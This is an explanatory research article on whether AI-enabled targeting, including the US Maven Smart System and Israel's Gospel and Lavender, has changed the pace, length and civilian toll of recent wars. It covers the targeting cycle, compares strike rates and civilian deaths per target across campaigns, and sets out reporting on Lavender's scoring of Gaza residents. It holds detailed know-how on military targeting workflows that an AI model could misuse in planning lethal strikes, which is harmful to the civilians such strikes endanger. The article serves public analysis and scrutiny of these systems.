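# Has AI-enabled targeting changed how long recent wars last and how many people they kill?

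## What is AI-enabled targeting, and how are a war's length and lethality measured?

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to find, identify, rank or track what an armed force attacks. Some of this software runs in headquarters, where it sifts intelligence and proposes targets to officers, and some runs on small computers inside drones. The Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli armies all use AI-enabled targeting, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled targeting also played a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran.

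Researchers disagree about whether AI-enabled targeting has changed how many people die in recent wars or how soon the wars end. Shereshevsky, who teaches the law of war at the University of Haifa, finds opposite effects plausible in theory. The software might help soldiers tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or it might give them many wrong targets that they approve without checking properly. Only measurement can show which effect occurs, but measuring is difficult because people use "AI" for very different systems and count deaths and a war's length in different ways.

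### One truck through the targeting cycle

Armed forces attack targets by following a routine called the targeting cycle. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for a target that appears at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a truck that carries shells to a gun battery and parks beside a barn each evening.

To find the truck, somebody has to notice it in hours of drone video. Project Maven, the US military's first AI project, began with this job in 2017, with software that picks out objects in footage analysts have no time to watch. To fix the truck, officers turn more sensors on the spot until they have identified it and know its location precisely enough to hit it. Software can help by matching the video with a satellite picture or an intercepted radio call. Then they track the truck. If it drives under trees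 and the drone loses it, the staff go back to fixing it, or even to finding it.

The step that the Air Force calls "target" consists mostly of checking, and it can be the longest step. Staff choose a weapon, consult the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on whom it may attack and how much expected civilian harm it accepts), estimate the harm to people nearby, and get permission. The choice of weapon depends on the weather, the range, the fuel and munitions in stock, the other missions under way and the enemy's defences, and software changes few of those. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one use for AI in this step. Target Workbench, a program from the US company Palantir, has optional AI that scans data for signs of civilians at risk. If it found a family living in the barn, the staff might delay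 or cancel the strike.

To engage, a commander sends the order and a crew fires. On some drones, software steers the last stretch of the flight. To assess, analysts look at new pictures of the barn, perhaps using image recognition, and decide whether to attack again.

The truck is a "dynamic" target, one that staff notice too late to include in the day's plan. A depot they have studied for months can go through a slower, "deliberate" process and wait in a target bank, a stored list of targets ready for attack. According to the Air Force, when staff hurry, they give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and sometimes use an unsuitable munition, which raises the risk that the attack will fail or harm bystanders. Saving time at one step also doesn't always make the whole process much faster. If software finds the truck in a minute instead of an hour, but getting permission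 and a free aircraft still takes three hours, the bomb falls after about three hours instead of four.

### Three uses of AI

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people who debate military AI should avoid the term "AI" as far as they can and name the system they mean, because the faults of one kind of system often do not apply to another. Effects on deaths often do not carry over either, so this section distinguishes three uses.

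Decision-support systems analyse intelligence and propose targets or courses of action, and people then decide whether to act on them. Israel's Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, is a well-known example. Any effect of such a system should appear as more targets or faster approval of them.

Intelligence fusion combines data from many sensors into one shared picture. *From Ukraine to Gaza* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024) describes how neural networks in Ukraine combine ground photographs, drone video and satellite images. Fusion alone shows officers what is where but does not recommend attacks. In practice, fusion systems can do more than this. Palantir's MetaConstellation fuses satellite, radar and social-media data, but it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met, and Wood and colleagues think it is likely to contribute directly to strikes.

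Software for recognition and terminal guidance runs on the weapon itself. It can raise the number of hits per launch but does little to increase the number of targets a headquarters knows about. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software usually handles single tasks, such as target recognition, tracking or navigation, rather than the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target.

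Autonomous weapons are a further category that only partly overlaps with these. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person choosing that target. Some contain no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems can be autonomous but generally run on simple fixed rules. A decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision. The legal literature has focused heavily on autonomous weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) complain in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has received comparatively little attention.

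### Drones are not the same thing as AI

Much of the confusion about AI in Ukraine comes from drones. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties (killed and wounded) to drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at over 95% (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure separates drones that use AI from those that don't.

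The typical weapon behind these figures is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small attack aircraft whose pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera. It needs a control link, an explosive charge and a trained pilot, but not machine learning, which it rarely had until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, could identify only about 10,000 drones that definitely used AI guidance among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine put on contract in 2024. That is a minimum of roughly 0.5 per cent.

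The figure is old. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale arrival of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range FPVs and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls the technology "fairly standard issue" on FPVs, although Bondar suspects, in the same article, that marketing drives much of the talk. Neither article gives a current percentage, so they don't establish whether the share is still tiny, nearly total or somewhere in between.

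Even when a drone has the software, a person generally flies it to the area and picks the target, and the software keeps tracking the target if jamming cuts the link. The Institute for the Study of War described this division of labour in its 2025 report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN still reported in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* that AI could not fully replace the operator. There are some exceptions. Martyshchenko's *Found, Hit. Already Without an Operator*, a Radio Svoboda report in Ukrainian, quotes an account of software that marks a target from a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has seen it.

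Many pilots instead control their drones through a fibre-optic cable. These drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. A cable has no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can keep control all the way to the target with no AI on board. Evidence that drones caused an effect therefore doesn't show whether AI contributed to it.

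### The measures

The number of targets struck per day measures how active an army is, but it depends on what the army counts as a target. A barracks with twelve buildings may count as one target or twelve. An army may also attack the same target several times, so the numbers of strikes, bombs and targets can differ.

Hits per launch is the share of launched weapons that reach their intended targets. A brigade that leaves out drones lost on the way will report a higher rate than it would if it counted every launch. A hit also doesn't always kill anyone, since the vehicle may be empty or the charge may fail.

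Deaths per day is the simplest measure of a war's lethality. Anyone compiling it has to decide whether to count soldiers, civilians or both, and whether to include people who die of hunger or untreated illness. For soldiers, the ratio of killed to wounded also shows how often injuries are fatal, which the death rate does not. An army with 1,000 killed and 3,000 wounded has the same number of casualties as an army with 2,000 killed and 2,000 wounded, but twice as many of the second army's casualties die. Body armour, the type of weapon and the speed of evacuation all affect this ratio. An analyst who knows only the number killed, and multiplies it by three to estimate the wounded, has assumed the ratio and cannot then use it as evidence that anything changed.

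The civilian share is the proportion of the dead who were not fighters. It can fall even as more civilians die. If 300 of 1,000 dead are civilians, the share is 30%. If the war grows and 1,250 of 5,000 dead are civilians, the share drops to 25%, though more than four times as many civilians have died. The share also depends on how the people counting the dead classify those whose role is unknown.

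A war's measured length depends on how the compiler treats ceasefires that break down. Suppose a war has 40 days of fighting, a 20-day truce, and 40 more days of fighting before a lasting peace. A compiler who treats the truce as the end of the war will record two wars of 40 days each. Counting only days of combat gives one war of 80 days, and counting from the first shot to the last gives one of 100. The choice also changes the death rate. If 6,000 people died before the truce and 2,000 after it, the war killed 80 people a day by the 100-day count and 100 a day by the 80-day count. If it is recorded as two wars, the first killed 150 people a day and the second killed 50. Any of these rules is defensible, but wars should be compared using the same rule. If people keep dying during the truce, the compiler must also decide how much violence can occur before it no longer counts as a ceasefire.

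The length so far of a war still under way is only a minimum. An average that leaves out ongoing wars will make recent wars look short, since the long ones have not finished yet.

### From more targets to a different ending

The claim that AI makes wars deadlier, or shorter, is a chain of smaller claims. AI gives an army more targets or better ones. The army then strikes more often, or hits more often. More people die as a result, and those losses change how the war ends. Simple arithmetic shows where the chain can break:

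```
deaths per day = attacks per day × hits per attack × deaths per hit
total deaths   = deaths per day × days of war
```

If an army launches 100 drones a day, 20 hit, and each hit kills half a person on average, the drones kill 10 people a day. Guidance software that doubles the hits to 40 would also double the deaths if each hit remained as lethal. But if the enemy learns to move in ones and twos, and each hit then kills only a quarter of a person on average, the drones still kill 10 people a day despite hitting twice as often.

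Generating more targets may also fail to produce more strikes. Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 in a day. An air force able to strike ten targets a day would exhaust the analysts' list in ten days, but with the AI system it could keep bombing indefinitely. An air force able to strike only one target every four days would strike about 91 in the year, so the analysts' list would be enough. Extra targets matter when an army would otherwise run out, and this situation particularly worries Shereshevsky. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies leave many alone partly because they lack the capacity to attack them all. Software that expands this capacity removes that limit without anyone breaking the law. He presents this as a theoretical argument and has no measurements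 for it.

The last link, between striking targets and ending a war, is the least direct. US Air Force doctrine holds that a target matters only because of what it lets the enemy do, and it warns staff against "blind target servicing", which is working through a list of targets without regard to the objective. An army can strike many targets this way without bringing a settlement closer. Theorists also disagree about how losses affect a government's decision to stop fighting. And a faster rate of killing doesn't necessarily mean more deaths overall. If deaths rise from 10 to 20 a day and the war ends after 100 days instead of 200, 2,000 people die either way.

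AI could also lower the numbers. If it detects the family in the barn, the army may carry out one fewer strike, or the same number of strikes with fewer civilian deaths.

### The counterfactual and the rival causes

The effect of an AI system is the difference between the war that took place and the same war without the system. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers approximate it with other comparisons. They can compare an army before and after it adopted the software, but the difference will include the effects of everything else that changed at the time. They can also compare units that have the software with units that do not, but this works badly if commanders give new equipment to their best units.

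The effect of AI-enabled targeting also depends on what the army would have done without it. Shereshevsky leaves open whether, in a dense city and between bitter enemies, destruction would have been meaningfully lower without decision-support systems, or whether the attackers would have pursued widespread targeting anyway, up to the limit of what human analysts could manage. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with drones. AI guidance may look like a large gain when compared with a jammed radio drone, but the gain could be small or nil when compared with a fibre-optic drone, which the unit might well have used instead.

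Six other causes can produce the changes that people credit to AI:

- Munitions. More shells, bombs or drones mean more strikes with no improvement in targeting. Molloy puts Ukraine's monthly use of FPV drones at about 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025. The earlier figure looks low beside the nearly 2 million drones on contract that year, but a large rise took place in the same year to which Axe dates the spread of AI guidance. A simple comparison of 2024 with 2025 cannot tell the two apart.
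- Air superiority. Once an air force has destroyed the enemy's radars and missiles, its crews can fly more often, stay longer and drop cheaper bombs from closer in. Strikes per day may jump that week whatever software the planners use.
- Rules of engagement. If a command accepts more civilian deaths per strike, officers can approve targets that they would have refused the day before. Both the number of strikes and the civilian share can then rise.
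- Population density. The same bomb kills more people in an apartment block than in a field, and density changes during a war as people flee from one district and crowd into another.
- Tactics. Soldiers who attack on foot across open ground die faster than soldiers who stay in bunkers. Fighters who operate from tunnels under homes change who else dies with them.
- Troop numbers. With twice as many soldiers at the front and the same risk for each, twice as many die. Deaths per thousand troops corrects for this, if anyone knows how many troops there were.

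These causes can also combine with AI, and then there may be no clear way to divide the result between them. Suppose an army strikes 10 targets a day. Software alone would raise this to 20, and so would looser rules of engagement alone. Together they would raise it to 40, because officers would have twice as many candidates and approve twice the proportion of them. Of the 30 extra strikes, 10 would have come from the software alone, 10 from the looser rules alone, and 10 only from having both.

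## Has AI raised the pace of air strikes?

AI targeting would affect deaths first by changing how many targets an air force strikes in a day. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets and Israeli aircraft hit hundreds more. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes the rate as new for US precision strikes and "seemingly enabled" by AI. But AI may not explain the pace, because the two air forces also had large numbers of aircraft, target lists that staff had prepared long before, and an enemy whose air defences Israel had already damaged in 2024 and 2025.

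### From sensor feed to strike order

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how staff use it. The truck beside the barn can again serve as the example target.

Maven first combines data from different sources. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 of them. They can include drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Before Maven, analysts looked these up in separate systems and sometimes compared printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

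Computer-vision models then search the pictures for objects they were trained to recognise. When a model detects the truck, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst accepts or rejects the label. The Pentagon wanted this because of the volume of imagery. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the pictures the company collects in a single day.

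The truck is now on a list of targets. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have the system sort targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. If an officer selects the truck, the system ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it and shows the time to strike, distance and fuel each would need. The officer chooses one and sends the order from the same screen. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

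Palantir added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary English and have it summarise reports or draft courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Such a model might show, for instance, that trucks visit a barn only on nights before the guns fire. Language models also help with paperwork, including the slow process of deciding which intelligence may be shared with allies.

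People still have to approve the attack. Maven sends the request up the chain of command electronically, so it reaches the commander sooner, but the commander may take as long as before to consider it. RUSI says that AI tools now perform or assist with tasks that include estimating harm to civilians, and that it is unclear how closely people supervised those tools in Iran.

### The Gospel

Less is publicly known about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli system that proposes structures as targets, rather than people as Lavender, another Israeli system, does. Airwars, a British group that documents civilian deaths from air strikes, summarises reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). In that account, the software selects a structure, an operator reviews the proposal very quickly, and the air force attacks.

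+972 also reported that the Gospel let staff find new targets fast enough to keep bombing over a long period. In earlier fighting, Israel had attacked 100 to 200 targets a day, and at that rate its air force ran out of targets with military value.

*La fureur tombée du ciel*, a study by Noël and Tenenbaum (2026) for the French institute Ifri, traces the shortage to the 2006 war in Lebanon, when Israel's chief of staff judged after ten days that further strikes were achieving less and less. Over the next two decades, the Israeli military put more people on targeting, simplified its procedures, loosened its rules of engagement, shortened the chain of decisions and let lower-ranking officers decide. Noël and Tenenbaum think that each of these changes sped up the work, and that AI tools, which arrived around 2020 and spread mainly after October 2023, sped up some of the tasks further. A comparison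 of 2006 with 2023 therefore measures the combined effect of AI and the other changes.

### How much faster did staff become?

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Soldiers and programmers together practised finding, choosing and attacking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. Using Maven, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

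Probasco does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, errors or something else, and publishes no measurements, so it is unclear whether each person literally did the work of a hundred. Probasco was studying how the army had managed to develop the software, and relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had taken part and a visit to one exercise. Practice targets are also easier to find than an enemy who hides. In one case bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

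Some of the gain may have nothing to do with machine learning. Probasco notes that without Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images and handled much of the process manually. Connecting the databases would have helped them even if no algorithm had marked anything on the images. The cell also did the same work as the one from 2003 with a hundredth of the people, which reduces staffing but doesn't yet make strikes faster. The often-repeated figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour was a goal of army leaders, and it includes decisions not to attack.

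Two other widely repeated claims are that computer vision made US targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. CSIS traces the fivefold figure to an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book *Project Maven*. The official, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages Maven's computer vision, told Manson that the United States had gone from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the number rose to 5,000 with language models.

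The official's starting figure looks low compared with the 2003 Iraq war. The US-led coalition struck 19,898 aim points there in about 30 days, or roughly 660 a day, fourteen years before Project Maven existed. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and one target can have several. If each target had three, the coalition still struck about 220 targets a day, more than twice the official's figure. The official may have meant a narrower process, such as the output of one headquarters.

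US forces struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. That is about 7% of the top figure for Maven, 5,000 targets a day. If Maven could process that many, something other than its capacity limited the pace of strikes.

Officials nonetheless cite the 13,000 targets as evidence of what Maven can do. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits the system with helping forces to strike across the whole battlefield. A spokesperson added that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the software, said in an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) that AI had made the campaign "substantially more productive". The usage figures are better evidence,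 but they show only that staff relied on Maven heavily, not how many of the 13,000 targets the same staff would have struck without it.

### Targets per day, campaign by campaign

Airwars compared the opening of the Iran war with earlier campaigns, using the numbers of targets that the US and Israeli militaries announced. The table below shows those totals with recalculated daily rates.

| Campaign | Announced targets | Period | Targets per day |
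|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, September 2024, first day | 1,600 | 1 day | 1,600 |
| Iran 2026, opening | about 4,000, partly estimated | 100 hours | about 960 |
| Gaza 2023 | 11,000 | 26 days | 423 |
| Lebanon 2024, to the ceasefire | 12,500 | about 65 days | about 190 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen 2025 | over 1,000 | 52 days | 19 |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | first 6 months | about 16 |

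Airwars miscounts the days for Gaza. It divides the total by 23 days and gets 478 a day, but 7 October to 1 November is 26 days if both dates count, which gives 423. Its day counts for Yemen and for Iran in June 2025 are correct. The Lebanon rate for the longer period is too high if Israel's total includes strikes from before the escalation on 23 September 2024.

The Iran row is partly an estimate. The American figure is an official total. For the Israeli figure, Airwars took the 500 targets that Israel announced for the first day and assumed the same number on each of the next three days, for a total of 2,000. Israel later put its total for the whole war at about 4,000, so the estimate implies that it hit half of them in the first tenth of the campaign. That is possible, since the pace did fall later, but nobody has confirmed it.

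The US and Israeli militaries also seem to mean different things by a target. i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* reports that Israel's 4,000 targets contained more than 10,800 "strike points". *IDF Sums Up War in Iran and Lebanon* (Shoval, 2026) reports that Israel used 19,000 munitions and the US Air Force 17,000. That is almost five munitions for each Israeli target and 1.3 for each of the 13,000 American ones. American targets may therefore be closer to what Israel calls strike points, and adding the two countries' totals would probably mix individual buildings with whole bases.

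A bigger problem is that Airwars compared the first 100 hours in Iran with a 26-day average for Gaza. Air forces often strike faster at the start of a war, when they have a full list of targets and the enemy has not yet scattered. Over the whole Iran war, the US struck 342 targets a day and Israel about 100. The combined rate of roughly 440 a day is almost the same as in Gaza. Counting Israeli strike points instead of targets raises the Iran figure to about 600 a day, but the Gaza total would then need to be recounted the same way.

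Airwars leaves the 2003 invasion of Iraq out of its comparison because it considers a war fought mainly by ground troops too different. Noël and Tenenbaum include it and count about 665 aim points a day, slightly more than the 595 in the Iran war. Three quarters of the strikes in Iraq supported ground troops, who find many of the targets themselves, while none did in Iran. The Iraq campaign shows that an air force could reach this sort of daily total without AI, but because of this difference it doesn't rule out that AI contributed in Iran.

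Coalition aircraft flew 1,380 sorties a day in the 2003 Iraq war and 470 a day in 2026, while the number of strikes per sortie rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Better target information could have contributed to that rise, but so could aircraft that carry more guided bombs, or missiles launched from ships and the ground, which add strikes without adding sorties.

### Which stage was the slowest?

Extra targets speed up a bombing campaign only if the air force would otherwise run out of them. Whether AI made a campaign faster therefore depends partly on whether the air force was short of targets or of something else, such as aircraft, bombs or rested crews.

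More targets would hardly have produced more air strikes in Iraq in 2003, because commanders already had more approved targets than were hit. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003) reports that they requested 30,542 targets and got approval for 25,240, of which 19,898 were hit. More than a fifth of the approved targets were never struck. Many of the requests were for bombers to patrol an area, so the totals are not counts of known buildings.

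Gaza in 2023 was close to the opposite case. Flights are very short, and +972 reported that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets in earlier rounds of fighting. If a shortage of targets was limiting the pace, a system that proposes buildings quickly could raise it directly. The rate rose from between 100 and 200 a day to 423, and Israel kept it up for almost four weeks. This is the strongest case in the comparison for an effect of AI. But the two- to fourfold rise is the combined effect of the Gospel, looser rules, extra staff and whatever else had changed, and the Israeli military has not published the figures needed to separate them.

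Iran is at least 1,500 kilometres from Israel, so strikes there take many flying hours and a lot of fuel. Noël and Tenenbaum note that Israel had barely enlarged its fleet of refuelling aircraft, though it still put more than 200 of its roughly 300 aircraft in the air. According to an investigation by The Economist that Hvylya summarises, the allies are thought to have flown more offensive sorties on the first day than the United States did on the first day of serious fighting in either 1991 or 2003, when it flew about 1,300 each time.

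The main limit on the pace of US strikes seems to have changed from week to week. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces spent the opening day working through a long-standing target list. The pace then eased, probably because commanders were saving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It picked up again between days 7 and 10, when Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to come closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. After day 10 it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. In the last two weeks the average was 273, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026).

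AI isn't needed to explain this sequence up to day 10. The rest is harder to reconcile with the large claims about Maven. CSIS thinks that the military probably added targets more slowly once it had used up the original list, because staff have to identify each new target, check it and plan an attack on it. A system that can process thousands of targets a day should have prevented that shortage. The human checks may have been too slow, or Iran may have had few worthwhile targets left. There may also have been no real shortage, and tired crews may account for the whole decline.

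AI is more likely to have sped up strikes on the targets that turned up during the war. According to the Pentagon, some 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. That is about 105 a day. When a missile launcher is about to drive off, detecting it or assigning a weapon to it a few minutes faster could let an armed aircraft overhead hit it in time. But nobody has published how long staff took to process these targets, or how many launchers got away.

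Most of the remaining 9,000 or so targets could have been stored in a target bank, a list prepared before the war. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counts more than 1,450 defence-industry targets among those struck, and factories can be listed in advance because they don't move. Israel's preparation is better documented. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Israeli military intelligence identified more than 5,000 new targets after the war of June 2025. If most of that work took place in the eight months before the next war, analysts added about 20 targets a day, and the air force then struck about 100 a day. It could strike at that rate only because so many targets had already been identified. AI may well have helped to identify them, but its effect would then be on the pace of preparation before the war, which the daily strike rate during the war does not measure.

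Israel's campaigns against Iran in June 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison of pace because the air force, enemy and distance were the same. Noël and Tenenbaum count AI tools among the methods behind both. Israel struck 75 targets a day in 2025 and about 100 a day in 2026, a rise of a third if the military counted targets the same way. Most of the apparent leap from 75 to 960 in the table comes from including American strikes and counting only the first four days.

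The pace of strikes in Yemen is harder to explain if the software sets it. Central Command was running Maven on 179 data sources in 2024, and Palantir had added a language model by the end of that year. In spring 2025 the same command bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, at a rate of 19 targets a day. The coalition against Islamic State had struck about 16 a day in 2014, before Maven existed. A year after the Yemen campaign, US forces struck eighteen times as many targets per day in Iran as in Yemen. The software had improved by then, but the size of the force, the number of targets worth bombing and the aims of the war had changed far more.

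### Civilian deaths per target

A faster campaign could kill more civilians by hitting more places. It could also make each strike more dangerous to civilians, if staff check less carefully when they hurry. Dividing civilian deaths by the number of targets gives a crude test of the second possibility. The next table gives this ratio for the campaigns where Airwars' count of civilian deaths and the announced number of targets cover roughly the same period.

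| Campaign | Targets per day | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen 2025 | 19 | at least 258 | about 26 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 75 | over 200 | about 22 |
| Gaza 2023, first month | 423 | over 6,000 | about 46 |
| Lebanon 2024, first day | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 17 |

The deaths in the Gaza figure cover a month, but the targets cover only 26 days. The figure therefore uses an estimate of about 13,100 targets for the full month, assuming Israel kept up the same pace. Without this adjustment, the Gaza figure would be 55.

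Across the four wars, deaths per target did not rise with the pace of strikes. Lebanon had by far the fastest day of strikes and the fewest deaths per target, while the slow campaign in Yemen killed more people per target than those in Lebanon or Iran. Gaza had far more deaths per target than the others, at a middling pace. Airwars names population density, the type of target, the rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence as influences on civilian harm, and all of them differed between these wars. Haste may still have made strikes more dangerous within any one campaign, but comparing averages from different wars can't show whether it did.

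But the pace of strikes greatly affects the total number of deaths. Israeli strikes killed at least 271 civilians in Lebanon in one day, more than Airwars recorded in 52 days of American bombing in Yemen, because there were so many more strikes that day.

These ratios depend on which targets militaries choose to announce and on death counts that are mostly minimums. According to The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns*, documentation of the June 2025 strikes suffered when protests, a violent crackdown and then another war followed within months. The true figure for that campaign could be much higher than 22.

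The 2026 war is not in the table because its best civilian count comes from a different organisation and covers a different period from the target totals. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint report by Human Rights Activists in Iran, Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, records at least 1,443 civilian deaths up to 23 March. Dividing that by the 15,000 targets the allies had announced by day 14 gives fewer than 10 deaths per 100 targets, and including targets from the following ten days would lower the rate further. But Airwars cites an earlier report of more than 1,100 civilian deaths by 4 March, when the allies had struck about 4,000 targets, or about 27 deaths per 100. Both counts include more than 170 deaths from a single strike on a school in Minab.

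## Did AI-assisted targeting raise the civilian death toll in Gaza?

In Airwars' data, Gaza in 2023 had more civilian deaths per target than the other campaigns, and Israel's air force had repeatedly run short of targets there. If AI-enabled targeting has raised the civilian death toll in any war, Gaza is a likely example. Most of the dispute is about Lavender, the system that marks people as targets rather than buildings.

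### How officers describe Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The reporters spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They identified none of the officers by more than an initial.

Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar traits and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

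A person whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. The list peaked at 37,000 names, but an officer called B. said the number depended on where the army set the threshold. The army lowered the threshold when targets ran short.

For about two weeks, Lavender was used only as a supporting tool. Staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. After that, officers could adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women.

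Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the listed people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks, and another put the limit at 15. Three said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive munitions, and that these usually brought down the whole house.

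The 10% error rate probably understates how often strikes were aimed at the wrong person. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three stages: deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying individuals, and locating them. The army's sample tested only the second. On who counted as a target, someone who had worked with the data-science team said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to flag civilians. On locating targets, B. said that most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The error rate would also normally be higher at thresholds below the one used for the sample.

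Even a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The Lieber Institute at West Point concludes that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians as Hamas members. That is an estimate of wrong names on the list, though, and the army did not bomb everyone on it.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military disputes most of this. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must verify every target independently and staff assess the expected civilian harm case by case. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their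 homes. Days later, according to UPI (2024), a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

The denial that any software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the intelligence unit's AI centre. In footage obtained by +972, he described a system that rates other Palestinians by their similarity to known Hamas operatives. He said staff then choose the threshold score, and stressed that people make the final decision.

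The best evidence on how carefully officers checked the names is a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Kingsley and three colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Their sources described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is close to the military's own description. At least eight officers said that units differed in how much they checked. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

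Both accounts may therefore be true, but of different units. No public source reports how many strikes followed a 20-second check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but also that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

### How many people died

Gaza's Ministry of Health had counted 49,090 violent deaths by 5 January 2025. Its totals do not separate fighters from civilians. Independent research suggests the totals are too low, although critics have accused the ministry of inflating them.

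For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 households around the turn of 2025. Interviewers asked who had lived in the household on the day before the war and what had happened to each person. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match the pre-war population, they estimated 75,200 violent deaths (95% confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800). The ministry's count is 35% below that estimate.

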